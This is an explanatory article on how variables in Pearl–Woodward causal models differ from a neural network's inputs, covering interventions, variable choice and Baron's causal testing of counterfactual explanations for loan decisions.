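# How the variables of a causal model differ from a neural network's input variables

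## What is a variable in a causal model, and what is an input to a neural network?

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system depend on one another, which lets one work out what would happen if someone changed one of them. A neural network is a computer program that turns a list of numbers into a prediction, using arithmetic that its designers have tuned on past examples. Both are said to have "variables". As banks and hospitals have come to rely on networks for decisions, the people affected have wanted to know what caused a particular output. Answering that requires a causal model of the network, and the variables in that model need not be the numbers the network takes in.

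Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, calls the two kinds of variable PW-variables and ML-variables. A PW-variable is a variable in a causal model of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed. An analyst chooses it to represent some feature of a system. An ML-variable is an input to a trained machine-learning model, such as a column in a table of loan applicants, a pixel in an image, or a token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

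### Structural causal models and interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines a variable loosely, as something that can take various values. A variable might record whether Suzy throws a stone (1) or does not (0), or how much schooling someone has, from no high school (0) to a doctorate (5). The analyst has to state what each value stands for, because otherwise the model is only algebra.

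A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that fix the value of each from the values of others and from background factors. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob setting ranges from 0 to 3, and so does the meat's doneness, from raw to well done. The other variables that appear only on the right-hand side of the equations are yes/no. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, then the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. The model has no variable for oxygen, and its equations hold only while there is enough of it.

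Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame is low regardless of where the knob points. This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it. In the model, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leave the other equations alone. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because changing the flame affects only the things that depend on it. Pearl writes this intervention as do(Flame = 1).

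Setting a variable to a value is different from seeing that it has that value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the case of a barometer. Air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, but the reading has no effect on the storm. To put invented numbers on it, let pressure be low on 30% of days, let the barometer read "low" on exactly those days, and let storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. Then:

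- P(storm | reading = low) = 0.8
- P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The second figure is just the ordinary rate of storms. A low reading is a good reason to take an umbrella, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather.

But the experimenter must set the needle independently of the pressure. If they check the sky first and set the needle to match, readings and storms will still go together. Woodward therefore places conditions on what counts as an intervention on X for testing whether X affects Y, which Buijsman (2022) states formally in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*. Roughly, the intervention must take over X completely, affect Y only through X, and be statistically independent of Y's other causes. Giving patients a pill that helps only because they expect it to help breaks the second condition, since it affects recovery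 through their expectations and not through the drug. Pearl's version is more permissive, because one replaces the equation for X and need not describe any process that could bring the change about. The difference rarely matters for a network, at least when one can set each input separately, because changing one input and leaving the rest alone meets Woodward's conditions.

### Direct causes

According to Woodward's definition, as Baron quotes it, X is a direct cause of Y relative to a variable set V if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, with every other variable in V held fixed at some value. The variable set V contains all the PW-variables in the model.

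Because direct causation is defined relative to a variable set, a variable can be a direct cause in one model but not in another. In the grill model above, the gas level is not a direct cause of how well the meat cooks, because changing it makes no difference to the meat when the flame is held fixed at any level. But an analyst could leave Flame out and write Meat cooked = Gas level × Igniter × Meat on. Relative to that smaller set, the gas level is a direct cause. Both models are correct descriptions of the same grill.

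Holding the other variables fixed also reveals causes that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose that Z = bX and Y = aX + cZ, with a = −bc. The direct effect of X on Y then cancels its effect through Z, so changing X doesn't change Y. But if a separate intervention holds Z fixed, changing X does change Y. X is therefore a direct cause of Y even though it has no net effect on Y.

### A network as a function from a fixed list

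A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and returns an output. It is made up of units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights to make the network's outputs match the known answers in a set of examples as closely as possible. After training, the weights usually stay fixed.

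The list of inputs is also fixed. A network built for three inputs needs three numbers every time, in the same order and coded the same way, even if one of them has no effect on the output.

A very small loan network is enough to show this. It has one unit and three yes/no inputs: high income, high savings, and married. It approves the loan when

income + savings + 0 × married − 1.5 > 0

and refuses it otherwise.

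| High income | High savings | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | approve |

The table has no column for marriage because its weight is zero. An applicant needs both high income and high savings to get the loan. The example applicant has low income, low savings and no spouse, so the inputs are (0, 0, 0), the total is −1.5, and the network outputs a refusal.

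The married input is one case where the list of inputs and the causal model differ. It is an ML-variable because the network receives it with every application, but a structural causal model of the network leaves it out of the equation for the output. By convention, these equations omit any term that makes no difference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates by adding "0 × Meat cooked" to the equation for the gas level. An analyst may still include a PW-variable for marriage in the variable set, but no arrow will run from it to the output.

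The marriage entry doesn't affect the network's decisions, but someone who looked only at the bank's past records could easily think it did. Imagine 100 applicants, 50 of them married. Of the married applicants, 25 have both high income and high savings, compared with only 5 of the unmarried ones. The network approves these 30 people, so the records show that it approved half of the married applicants and a tenth of the unmarried. If an auditor changes the marriage entry to 1 for all 100 and reruns the applications, the network approves the same 30 people. As with the barometer, the correlation is not causal, though here anyone with access to the network can do the experiment in a few seconds.

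We can apply Woodward's definition with one PW-variable for each input and one for the output. Income is a direct cause of the output because, with savings held at 1, raising income from 0 to 1 turns a refusal into an approval. Savings is a direct cause by the same reasoning. Marriage is not a direct cause, because changing it does not change the output, whatever values the other inputs have.

After quoting the definition, Baron adds that holding variables fixed means setting them at their actual values. This matters for the applicant with neither income nor savings. If savings stay at their actual value of 0, raising income gives a total of −0.5, and the network still refuses. The same happens if savings are raised and income stays at 0. So on Baron's reading, neither income nor savings alone caused this refusal, while on the wording he quotes, both are direct causes of the output. The two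 should not be used interchangeably, because they suit different questions. The quoted wording, "at some value", which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suits a question about what the network's output depends on in general. Baron's reading is closer to what the applicant wants to know, which is what made the difference in this case.

### Choosing for prediction and choosing for change

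The two kinds of variable differ partly because people choose them for different purposes. Someone building a network wants inputs that are available and that improve its predictions. A barometer reading would be an excellent input to a network that forecasts storms, even though nobody can prevent a storm by moving the needle. A causal analyst wants variables that represent what could be changed and what would follow if it were.

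The causal order inside a network can be the reverse of the order in the world. Buijsman uses a stock example from philosophy, a flagpole and its shadow. In the world, the pole's height and the angle of the sun explain the length of the shadow. But if an algorithm calculates the pole's height from its shadow, the shadow's length helps explain the algorithm's output. Buijsman's point is that the causes in such an explanation are inputs to the algorithm, and that they may reverse the natural order as long as they match what happens inside it. The two orders don't conflict, because they describe different systems. Lengthening the shadow would change the algorithm's output but not the height of the pole.

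An input is also just a slot for a number, and it will often accept numbers that stand for nothing. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black. When the researchers searched for small changes to the inputs that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average, the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −0.3. The network can compute a prediction from these numbers, but they are meaningless as values of a PW-variable for race, because nobody has said what they represent. The researchers had to restrict the input to 0 or 1.

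### Counterfactual explanations and the origin of the two names

That search was part of a proposal for explaining automated decisions to the people they affect. Wachter and her co-authors had European data protection law in mind, and they wanted explanations that a company could give without revealing the internal workings of its system. In their example, a lender turns down a person with an income of £30,000, who learns that an income of £45,000 would have got them the loan. A counterfactual explanation like this one describes one way to change the model's inputs that would change its output, usually the smallest such change.

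To find one for an input x and a desired output y′, one looks for a new input x′ that keeps the following quantity small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an output that misses the target, and the second measures distance from the original input. One raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the distance by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs, which are easier to understand. In the loan network, if one counts changed entries instead, the nearest approved input to (0, 0, 0) is (1, 1, 0). The explanation would be: "Had your income and savings both been high, you would have received the loan."

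The proposed counterfactual explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change next time. Causal knowledge looks relevant to all three aims, but the paper acknowledges that it uses no causal model and treats the inputs as if they were independent of one another. It defends this choice on two grounds. First, counterfactuals can help people spot errors in their data, and for that purpose it is reasonable to treat errors as independent. Second, an accurate causal model of, say, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies would be very hard to build and even harder to explain to a lay audience.

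In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Chou, Moreira, Bruza and colleagues reviewed the many methods that grew out of this idea and criticized them for lacking a grounding in a formal theory of causality. Some researchers had built their search methods on Pearl's equations, but as Baron reads the criticism, it still applies to them, because they can use the mathematics of causal models to generate counterfactuals without checking that the counterfactuals pick out causes. A counterfactual can be true without being causal. For example, if you had not written the letter "a", you would not have written the word "party", but writing the "a" was part of writing the word, not a cause of it.

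For a network, the complaint seems weaker against any single counterfactual than against what people infer from a list of them. Changing an input and rerunning the network is already an intervention, so if the output changes, the input had a causal effect. But a list of smallest changes cannot assure an applicant who suspects that race affected a decision that it did not, since race might matter only in combination with other inputs or only at values further away. Wachter and colleagues had already noted that a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but that one leaving race unchanged is no evidence against such dependence.

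Baron replied to the complaint by testing counterfactual explanations against Woodward's definition, representing a network's inputs with PW-variables and intervening on those. He concluded that such explanations always identify at least one genuine cause, relative to some variable set, but are not guaranteed to identify all of them. He needed the two names for this test. If every PW-variable had to stand for exactly one input, no single variable in the model would match the explanation "had your income and savings both been high". If one PW-variable can stand for both inputs together, an intervention on it turns the refusal into an approval.

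A PW-variable can thus differ from an ML-variable by grouping several inputs or by standing for a fact about the applicant that an input only records. With images and text, it may stand for a concept such as tone, which corresponds to no single input. An analyst can also match PW-variables to states inside the network, which are not inputs.

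## How does the choice of variables change what counts as a cause?

When the smaller grill model left out the flame, the gas level became a direct cause of how well the meat cooked, because the model skipped the step between them. Something that was not a cause at all can also become one when an analyst keeps the same number of variables but describes the same facts in different terms. In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) observes that many methods of causal inference and many philosophical accounts of causation reach different conclusions depending on which variables a researcher uses. He assumes that some choices are better than others for causal analysis, and tries to say what makes them better.

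### The same facts in different variables

Suppose that y always equals x₁, and that x₂ can change without affecting x₁. If the variable set contains x₁, x₂ and y, then x₂ is not a cause of y, because changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed at any value does not change y.

Now define the sum s = x₁ + x₂, and use s in place of x₁. Because x₁ = s − x₂, the equation for y becomes:

y = s − x₂

If we hold s fixed and raise x₂ by 1, y falls by 1, so x₂ is a direct cause of y relative to the variable set {s, x₂, y}.

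| | x₁ | x₂ | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Raise x₂, hold x₁ fixed | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Raise x₂, hold s fixed | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The two claims about x₂ describe different interventions, so both can be true. Raising x₂ while holding s at 8 requires x₁ to drop from 3 to 2, and that drop is what lowers y. Both models give the same numbers throughout the table, and they don't contradict each other because they always give the same value of y for the same x₁ and x₂.

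Suppose a family spends x₁ on food and x₂ on rent, and the quality of its meals, y, depends only on x₁. A higher rent leads to worse meals if the family has a fixed amount to spend on food and rent together, but not if it pays the extra rent out of savings. So whether rent affects meals "with everything else fixed" depends on whether the food spending or the total stays the same.

The choice of pair makes no difference for prediction. Together, s and x₂ determine x₁, so a network that receives them has all the information it needs to predict y perfectly. The causal claims depend on the pair because they describe what happens when one quantity changes and the other is held fixed.

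Not every change of variables has this effect. Measuring x₁ in pounds instead of dollars changes nothing important, and if x₁ and x₂ are statistically independent, they stay independent when we recode each separately. But mixing them can create a correlation. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and have the same variance, the correlation between s and x₂ is about 0.71. This correlation gives an analyst some reason to suspect that one variable contains part of another. It is only a hint, because in a population of families who set their total budget first and then choose where to live, the total and the rent might be the independent pair.

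We also cannot avoid the choice by putting x₁, x₂ and s into the same set. If we hold x₁ and s fixed, we cannot vary x₂ to test whether it is a direct cause. Causal modellers usually require independent fixability, which means that one can set each variable to any of its values whatever the values of the others.

### Ambiguous interventions

Setting both s and x₂ leaves only one possible value for x₁. If someone sets a sum and nothing else, its parts could have many different values, and those parts may have different effects. The standard example is cholesterol. Total cholesterol consists mainly of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Imagine that a person's risk score is:

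risk = 2 × LDL − HDL

Two people can have the same total cholesterol of 200 but different risk scores. Someone with 150 of LDL and 50 of HDL has a score of 250, while someone with 100 of each has a score of 100. So even though we know the equation exactly, we can't give a single answer for what the risk would be if we set someone's total cholesterol to 200.

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value of the manipulated variable does not determine the values of the underlying causes. In their hypothetical example, HDL and LDL are each low or high. High HDL occurs in 20% of people and high LDL in 40%, independently of each other.

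| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

These figures give an overall heart disease rate of about 48%. Bringing everyone to a medium total could cut that to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol ends up high. Observing people who already have a medium total doesn't help much in predicting the result. About 61% of them have heart disease, but only because the harmful mix is more common among them than the protective one.

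According to Spirtes and Scheines, a researcher describing the effect of a medium total cholesterol level could report the whole range of possible effects, average over the possible mixes of HDL and LDL using an estimate of how likely each one is, or say that they can't tell. Reporting one of the possible figures as if it were the effect would be misleading, but a randomized trial would produce just such a figure. A drug that lowers total cholesterol does so by changing HDL and LDL in some particular way, and the results wouldn't show that another drug could reach the same total with the opposite effect on the heart.

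Whether an intervention on a sum is ambiguous depends on which effect is being considered. Spirtes and Scheines also consider a version in which heart disease depends only on the total, with a probability of 0.1 when it is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high. Setting the total to medium then gives a probability of 0.3, whichever mix produces it. But if HDL also causes a second disease, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, setting the total still has no definite effect on that disease.

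Ambiguous variables can also mislead researchers who never intervene on anything. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso look at algorithms that infer causal structure from which variables in the data are statistically independent. Suppose that HDL causes one disease and LDL causes another, and researchers measure only the two diseases and total cholesterol. The diseases are independent in the population as a whole but not among people with the same total, which doesn't fit the natural conclusion that cholesterol causes both. With the probabilities in Spirtes and Scheines's example, among people with a medium total, the LDL disease occurs in 78% of those who don't have the HDL disease and 49% of those who do. This is because someone without the HDL disease probably has low HDL, so their LDL must be high to give a medium total.

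Two variables that are independent in general, but dependent once we fix a third, are usually both causes of the third. A standard algorithm will therefore draw arrows from the diseases to total cholesterol, which is the wrong way round. Like ambiguity, being ill-defined depends on context. Casini and colleagues define it relative to a set of variables, and by their definition total cholesterol is well-defined in a set where the only other variable is dairy consumption.

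People sometimes use the same label for a different problem. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, discusses an argument about obesity by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman. Two trials might reduce obesity by the same amount, one through exercise and the other through diet, and end up with different death rates. Hernán and Taubman suggested that, for making policy, it may be better to study habits such as diet and exercise than obesity itself. But exercise could also affect death rates in ways unrelated to obesity. If that fully explains the difference, obesity has a definite effect, which the trials mixed with the other effects of exercise. Researchers might be able to estimate those other effects and subtract them. This correction would not work for total cholesterol, because even a perfect intervention on the total does not determine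 how much of it is LDL and how much is HDL.

Dong therefore proposes two conditions for a well-defined intervention on X. The effect of X on Y must be reasonably definite under ideal interventions, and researchers must be able to work out that effect from the intervention they actually have. An intervention on race may fail the first condition because people disagree about what race is, and so about what the intervention would have to change. The instruction to make a message more polite looks ambiguous in the same way as cholesterol, since many different wordings would satisfy it. Dong still sees reasons not to break every variable down into its parts. Coarse variables are often easier to measure and apply to more cases, which may justify accepting a small amount of ambiguity.

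### One variable or two

The number of variables can matter, as well as how they are defined. For example, an engineer sets a switch at a fork so that an approaching train takes the right-hand track. The two tracks rejoin farther on, and the train arrives at the station, as it would have if it had gone left. Did taking the right-hand track cause the train to arrive?

This question is about an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular outcome. For a simple case like this one, several theories, including Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's, use roughly the same test. We take a path from the possible cause to the outcome, hold any variables on other paths at their actual values, and check whether changing the possible cause changes the outcome.

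Suppose a model has a single variable for the switch, with the values "left" and "right". The train arrives for either value, so the position of the switch is not a cause of the arrival. Now suppose the model instead has two yes/no variables, R for whether the train travels on the right-hand track and L for whether it travels on the left-hand one. The train arrives if either variable is 1, and in fact R = 1 and L = 0. If we hold L at its actual value of 0 and change R to 0, the train does not arrive, so in this model travelling on the right-hand track is a cause of the arrival.

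As in the sum example, the two models represent different changes. The two-variable model allows R and L both to be 0, meaning the train is on neither track, and the single variable has no value for that. Which model is better depends on whether this could happen. If the switch always sends the train down one track or the other, the two-variable verdict depends on an impossible situation. If the train could derail, or something could block each track separately, the single variable leaves out a possibility that matters.

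### What makes some variables better than others?

Woodward asks what the variables are for, and he proposes criteria for choosing them when the aim is causal explanation rather than prediction. Rice (2024) lists seven of these criteria in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*. Three of them are that it should be clear what changing a variable would involve, that the change should have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest, and that it should be possible, at least in principle, to change the variable independently of the others. In the examples above, total cholesterol fails the second of these if the effect of interest is heart disease. Separate variables for the two railway tracks fail the third if the train must always be on one of them.

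Another criterion is stability, which means that a causal relationship should still hold when background conditions change. Total cholesterol does badly on this criterion too. In Spirtes and Scheines's population, 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease. If we swap the proportions, so that 40% of people have high HDL and 20% have high LDL, the figure drops to 29%. The body works the same way in both populations, and the probability of heart disease for each combination of HDL and LDL stays the same.

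Woodward also favours variables that satisfy the causal Markov condition, which means that once we know a variable's direct causes, it is statistically independent of everything except its effects. If total cholesterol were the common cause of the two diseases in the example from Casini and colleagues, knowing the total would make the diseases independent. Instead, knowing it makes them dependent, which suggests that the variable set is a poor one. The remaining criteria on Rice's list are that causes should come as close as possible to determining their effects and that the resulting causal graph should be accurate.

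Two further considerations are specificity and sparseness. A cause is specific in Woodward's sense if changing it gives fine control over the effect. Turning the grill's gas knob produces several different flames, while connecting or disconnecting the gas only determines whether there can be a flame. A sparse model has few arrows. The equation y = x₁ needs one arrow and y = s − x₂ needs two, so sparseness is a reason to use x₁.

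These criteria are rules of thumb, and they can conflict. The family that fixes its total budget first sets the total, s, and the rent, x₂, which is a reason to use those two variables. But the model with x₁ is sparser. The analyst has to decide whether the question is about the family's choices or about what makes the meals good.

### How much detail should a cause include?

Analysts also have to choose how finely to describe a cause. In the usual example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red and nothing else sees a scarlet target and pecks. Most people think "it was red" explains the peck better than "it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

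Woodward explains this preference by proportionality, the idea that a cause should have the right amount of detail for its effect. On his 2010 definition, an explanation should give accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and not distinguish between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect. "Scarlet or not scarlet" fails the first requirement because it wrongly implies that a crimson target would have prevented the peck. A variable with a separate value for every shade fails the second because it makes distinctions that don't affect the peck. "Red or not red" seems to meet both.

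Franklin-Hall argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014) that the definition doesn't support this conclusion. Woodward allows almost anything with at least two values to be a variable, so we can use one whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, so cause and effect match perfectly, and the definition gives us no reason to prefer "red".

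One could also require the variable to cover all the circumstances in which the pigeon would or would not peck. That rules out the scarlet-or-cyan variable, which doesn't cover green or crimson. But a pigeon may also peck because someone feeds it, tickles it or stimulates its brain with an electrode. The requirement then favours a variable that is 1 if the pigeon sees red *or* gets food *or* gets tickled *or* receives the stimulation, and 0 otherwise. Saying that the pigeon pecked because this variable was 1 tells us little more than that something happened that makes pigeons peck. Similarly, the best explanation for a fall in the number of rabbits would become that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, and so on, rather than just that there were more foxes.

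Franklin-Hall points out that requiring stability does not rule out a variable that combines a long list of causes. A long list depends on more background conditions than a short one does. Seeing red only works if there is enough light, for example, while food might work in the dark. But we can build these conditions into the variable, making it "red and enough light, or food and enough air for the smell to travel", and so on for every item. The resulting variable is maximally stable and covers every case, yet no scientist would use it. Franklin-Hall concludes that Woodward's theory needs a further restriction on variables. It might require them to stand for natural properties, which would be hard to reconcile with Woodward's wish to avoid metaphysics, or it might limit them according to human interests, such as what people can manipulate.

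Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that the requirement to cover more cases only makes sense for alternatives to the actual circumstance. A target that is cyan cannot also be scarlet or green, so these colours are alternatives. Being tickled is not an alternative to seeing red, because both can happen at once. This makes a difference to what each explanation lets us work out:

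- Moving from "scarlet or cyan" to "red or not red" loses nothing. If any change to a colour other than red would have prevented the peck, then a change to cyan would have.
- Moving from "red or not red" to the long list does lose something. We can no longer tell that changing the colour alone would have been enough. We learn only that the pigeon would not have pecked if we had removed the red target, the food, the tickling and everything else on the list.

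On Woodward's view, the purpose of an explanation is to identify changes that would have made the outcome different. Blanchard argues that, judged by that purpose, the long list is worse for another reason. It suggests that preventing a tickle might have prevented the peck, when nobody was tickling the pigeon. An explanation that mentions only red does not suggest this.

The unrelated items on the list made the explanation so uninformative, and Blanchard's principles remove them. The principles do not decide between "red" and "red, in enough light", since the light is neither an alternative to the colour nor irrelevant to the peck. But both of these explanations are informative, so choosing between them is a much smaller problem than the one Franklin-Hall raised.

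Woodward has since relaxed his definition and, as Blanchard reports, no longer objects to distinctions that make no difference to the effect. He now considers a variable with a value for every shade as acceptable as "red or not red". His reason is an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober in which X = 3 and X = 22 both lead to Y = 6. If X was 3, it seems odd to insist that the proper explanation of Y is that X was either 3 or 22.

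### Working with the variables one has

Researchers often can't use the variables that best meet these criteria, because nobody has measured them. Rice calls this the "tyranny of availability" and argues that the available data, mathematical techniques and computing power limit the choice of variables before researchers apply any causal criteria.

One of Rice's examples is a model of chronic wasting disease in mule deer. Deer move slowly through land with food and cover and quickly through land without them, so a model that treats the landscape as uniform would be inaccurate, but one that includes every small patch would take too long to run. The modellers averaged over blocks of 30 by 30 kilometres because that was the scale of the available data. Their simplified model simulated a year in 3.85 seconds, compared with 45 hours for the full version.

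Nobody needs to believe that a block of that size is a natural unit of deer behaviour. Rice concludes that when scientists call a set of variables the best, they should usually mean the best of those they could build a working model with. That seems right, but it doesn't justify a causal claim that the variables can't support. If a hospital has only recorded total cholesterol, its researchers will have to use that, and the effect of changing it will be just as ambiguous as before.

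### Is causation still objective?

If what counts as a cause depends on the variable set, and people choose the variable set, then people may seem to choose what causes what. The philosopher Michael Strevens raised this objection to Woodward's theory in 2007.

Woodward accepts that direct causation is relative to a variable set, but denies that causation in general is. On his view, X is a cause of Y, without qualification, if there is *some* variable set in which a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and an intervention on X changes Y with the variables off that chain held fixed. Adding a variable between X and Y can stop X from being a direct cause of Y, but not from being a cause. He also denies that choosing variables for a purpose makes the results subjective, because once someone has decided to look for causal explanations, the system determines which variables will provide them.

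He could not treat direct causation in the same way. If being a direct cause of the cooking in the grill model without the flame made the gas level a direct cause in every set of variables, we would have to draw an arrow from the gas to the meat even in the model that includes the flame. That model would then falsely imply that changing the gas level affects the meat while the flame stays fixed. We could instead reserve the term for causes with no possible steps in between, but then hardly any cause in biology or the social sciences would qualify.

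There is also a case for accepting that all causation is relative to a variable set. Exercise heats the body directly and cools it by making a person sweat, and under normal conditions the two effects roughly cancel out. Suppose they cancelled exactly, and someone knew about exercise and body temperature but not about sweating. On Woodward's view, this person would be right to say that exercise causes changes in body temperature, because it does so relative to a set that includes sweating. But they wouldn't know how to use this fact, since exercising more or less wouldn't change their temperature. This is awkward for a theory that treats causal knowledge as knowledge of how to change things.

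A defender of relativity would say instead that exercise is not a cause of body temperature relative to those two variables, but is a cause once we add sweating. On this view, causal claims are about a system that someone has marked off from its surroundings, so that interventions can come from outside. The claims are still objective once people have chosen the boundary, because people don't decide what happens when someone intervenes.

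The sum example is also a problem for Woodward's position. If being a cause relative to any one variable set is enough, then x₂ is a cause of y without qualification, because it is one in the set that contains s. Yet y equals x₁. Woodward could reply that raising x₂ with s fixed also lowers x₁, which affects y by a route that doesn't go through x₂, so it isn't a proper intervention on x₂. But this reply assumes that x₁ is the right variable to use. Woodward therefore seems to need his criteria for choosing variables to say what causes what, and not only to say which causal facts are worth knowing.

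The same difficulty affects Baron's conclusion that a counterfactual explanation always identifies at least one genuine cause relative to some variable set. This guarantee is weak if any variable set is allowed, because a suitable change of variables can turn a quantity that has no effect on the output into a cause. How much the guarantee helps someone understand a decision depends on whether the PW-variables in the set stand for changes that they would recognize as changes to their own case.

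## How can causal variables be matched to a model's inputs?

Baron builds each set of variables from a network's own list of inputs. An analyst may sort the inputs into groups, with one PW-variable for each group, but may not use the same input in two variables. The total of food and rent, which turned rent into a cause of bad meals, could not appear in a set alongside the rent because the total already contains the rent.

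Baron asks whether the information about causes that people get from a method of explaining outputs is always true, and whether it is always complete. To check this, he needs a way to find the causes that doesn't rely on that method.

### Matching inputs one at a time

The test goes as follows:

1. Pick the output to explain and an alternative to compare it with, such as a refusal rather than an approval. One PW-variable represents the output, and these are its only two values.
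2. Assign every input to exactly one of the other PW-variables.
3. Set each PW-variable to its actual value, which comes from the numbers the network received for this person.
4. Change one PW-variable, leave the others as they are, and rerun the network. Keep trying values until the output switches to the alternative or there are none left to try.
5. If the output switches, record the inputs in that variable as causal. Then move on to the next variable.

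Each input must belong to exactly one variable. An input that belongs to none is never tested, and an input that belongs to two makes the test impossible. Suppose V₁ stands for inputs 1 and 2, and V₂ stands for inputs 2 and 3. Changing input 2 as part of V₁ also changes V₂, which has to stay fixed. This set fails the requirement that each variable can be fixed independently of the others, as does a set containing a sum and all its parts.

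The simplest way to carry out step 2 is to give each input its own PW-variable. Baron's example is Sara, who is 25 and single, lives in Fitzroy, earns 60,000, and has savings of 20,000 and debts of 200,000. A bank's model rejects her loan application. The bank gives her a list of the smallest changes that would have led to approval: 4,000 more in income, 4,000 more in savings, or being six years younger. Each change alters one input and flips the output while the other inputs stay the same, so income, savings and age all pass the test. If, as Baron supposes, nothing else passes, the bank's list is both true and complete.

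Testing inputs one at a time can also fail to find any cause. In the small loan network, the applicant with low income, low savings and no spouse is still refused whichever single input we change, so no input on its own causes the refusal. This is probably the usual situation in larger networks. Baron cites Keane and Smyth's argument that counterfactuals changing only one input are extremely rare, and that many change 20 or more.

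### Matching inputs in groups

Baron therefore lets a PW-variable stand for several inputs. Its values are all the combinations of values those inputs can have. In the loan network, for example, a variable for income and savings has four values: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The analyst repeats the test for every way of dividing the inputs into groups.

If we put income and savings in one group and marriage in another, the first group is a cause of the applicant's refusal, because changing it from (0, 0) to (1, 1) leads to an approval. Baron calls both income and savings *part of a cause*, meaning that each is a cause only in conjunction with other inputs.

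He also gives a second version of Sara's story, in which each change on the bank's list involves two inputs:

| First version | Second version |
|---|---|
| Income up by 4,000 | Income up by 4,000, and married |
| Savings up by 4,000 | Savings up by 4,000, and debts down by 20,000 |
| Six years younger | Six years younger, and living in Carlton |

If the variables pair income with marital status, savings with debts, and age with suburb, each pair is a cause of the refusal in the second version. Marital status is then part of a cause, even if marrying without the extra income would not have got Sara the loan.

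### Two guarantees and two lists

Baron says that a method has *basic causal certification* if the causal information it gives people is guaranteed to be genuine. It has *complete causal certification* if it is also guaranteed to leave no causes out.

Smallest-change explanations pass the basic test. For any set of inputs in an explanation, even 20 of them, some variable set puts exactly those inputs into one group. Changing that group flips the output, so the group is a cause.

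Counterfactual explanations fail the completeness test because they only look for small changes. Suppose that changing either income or debts would flip the output, and that the income change is closer to the actual application. A search for the closest alternative returns income and leaves out debts, although both are causes. Sara might get her loan if she paid off all 200,000 of her debts, but a list of small changes would be unlikely to mention this. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people a diverse set of counterfactuals instead of only the closest one, which makes omissions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

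Whether a change counts as small also depends on how one measures distance. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that inputs are rarely directly comparable, because there is no meaningful way to map their numerical scales onto one another. There is no obvious fact about whether a change of 4,000 in savings is bigger than a change of six years in age. Someone has to choose the measure, and Baron imagines a dishonest bank that chooses one on which every change to race is further away than a change to something else, so that race never appears on the list.

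Baron proposes giving people two lists. One contains all the causes that the grouping procedure finds, and might look like this for a model with six inputs:

- Input 1 was a cause on its own.
- Inputs 2 and 3 were each parts of a single cause.
- Inputs 4, 5 and 6 were each parts of a single cause.
- There were no other causes.

The other list contains ordinary counterfactual explanations, limited to changes that are realistic for the person. Someone considering whether to contest a decision needs the complete list of causes, but that list may be poor practical advice, since Sara can't become 19 again and probably can't clear her debts. If the list of causes is very long, Baron suggests turning it into a searchable database. He is less committed to using the smallest changes for the practical list, because some psychological research suggests that people find typical cases more useful.

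### Inputs that the network ignores

A counterfactual explanation is a claim that changing certain inputs, and nothing else, would change the output. Basic certification groups exactly those inputs into one variable and tests whether changing that variable changes the output, so any true counterfactual explanation passes. Passing shows that the explanation describes what the network would do, and not just a correlation in the bank's records, but it doesn't show that all the inputs in the explanation were needed.

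In the loan network, for example, we can group all three inputs. Changing the group from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) gives a total of 0.5, and the network approves the loan, so the group is a cause. Marriage is a cause together with income and savings but not on its own, so by Baron's definition it is part of a cause, even though the network multiplies the marriage entry by zero.

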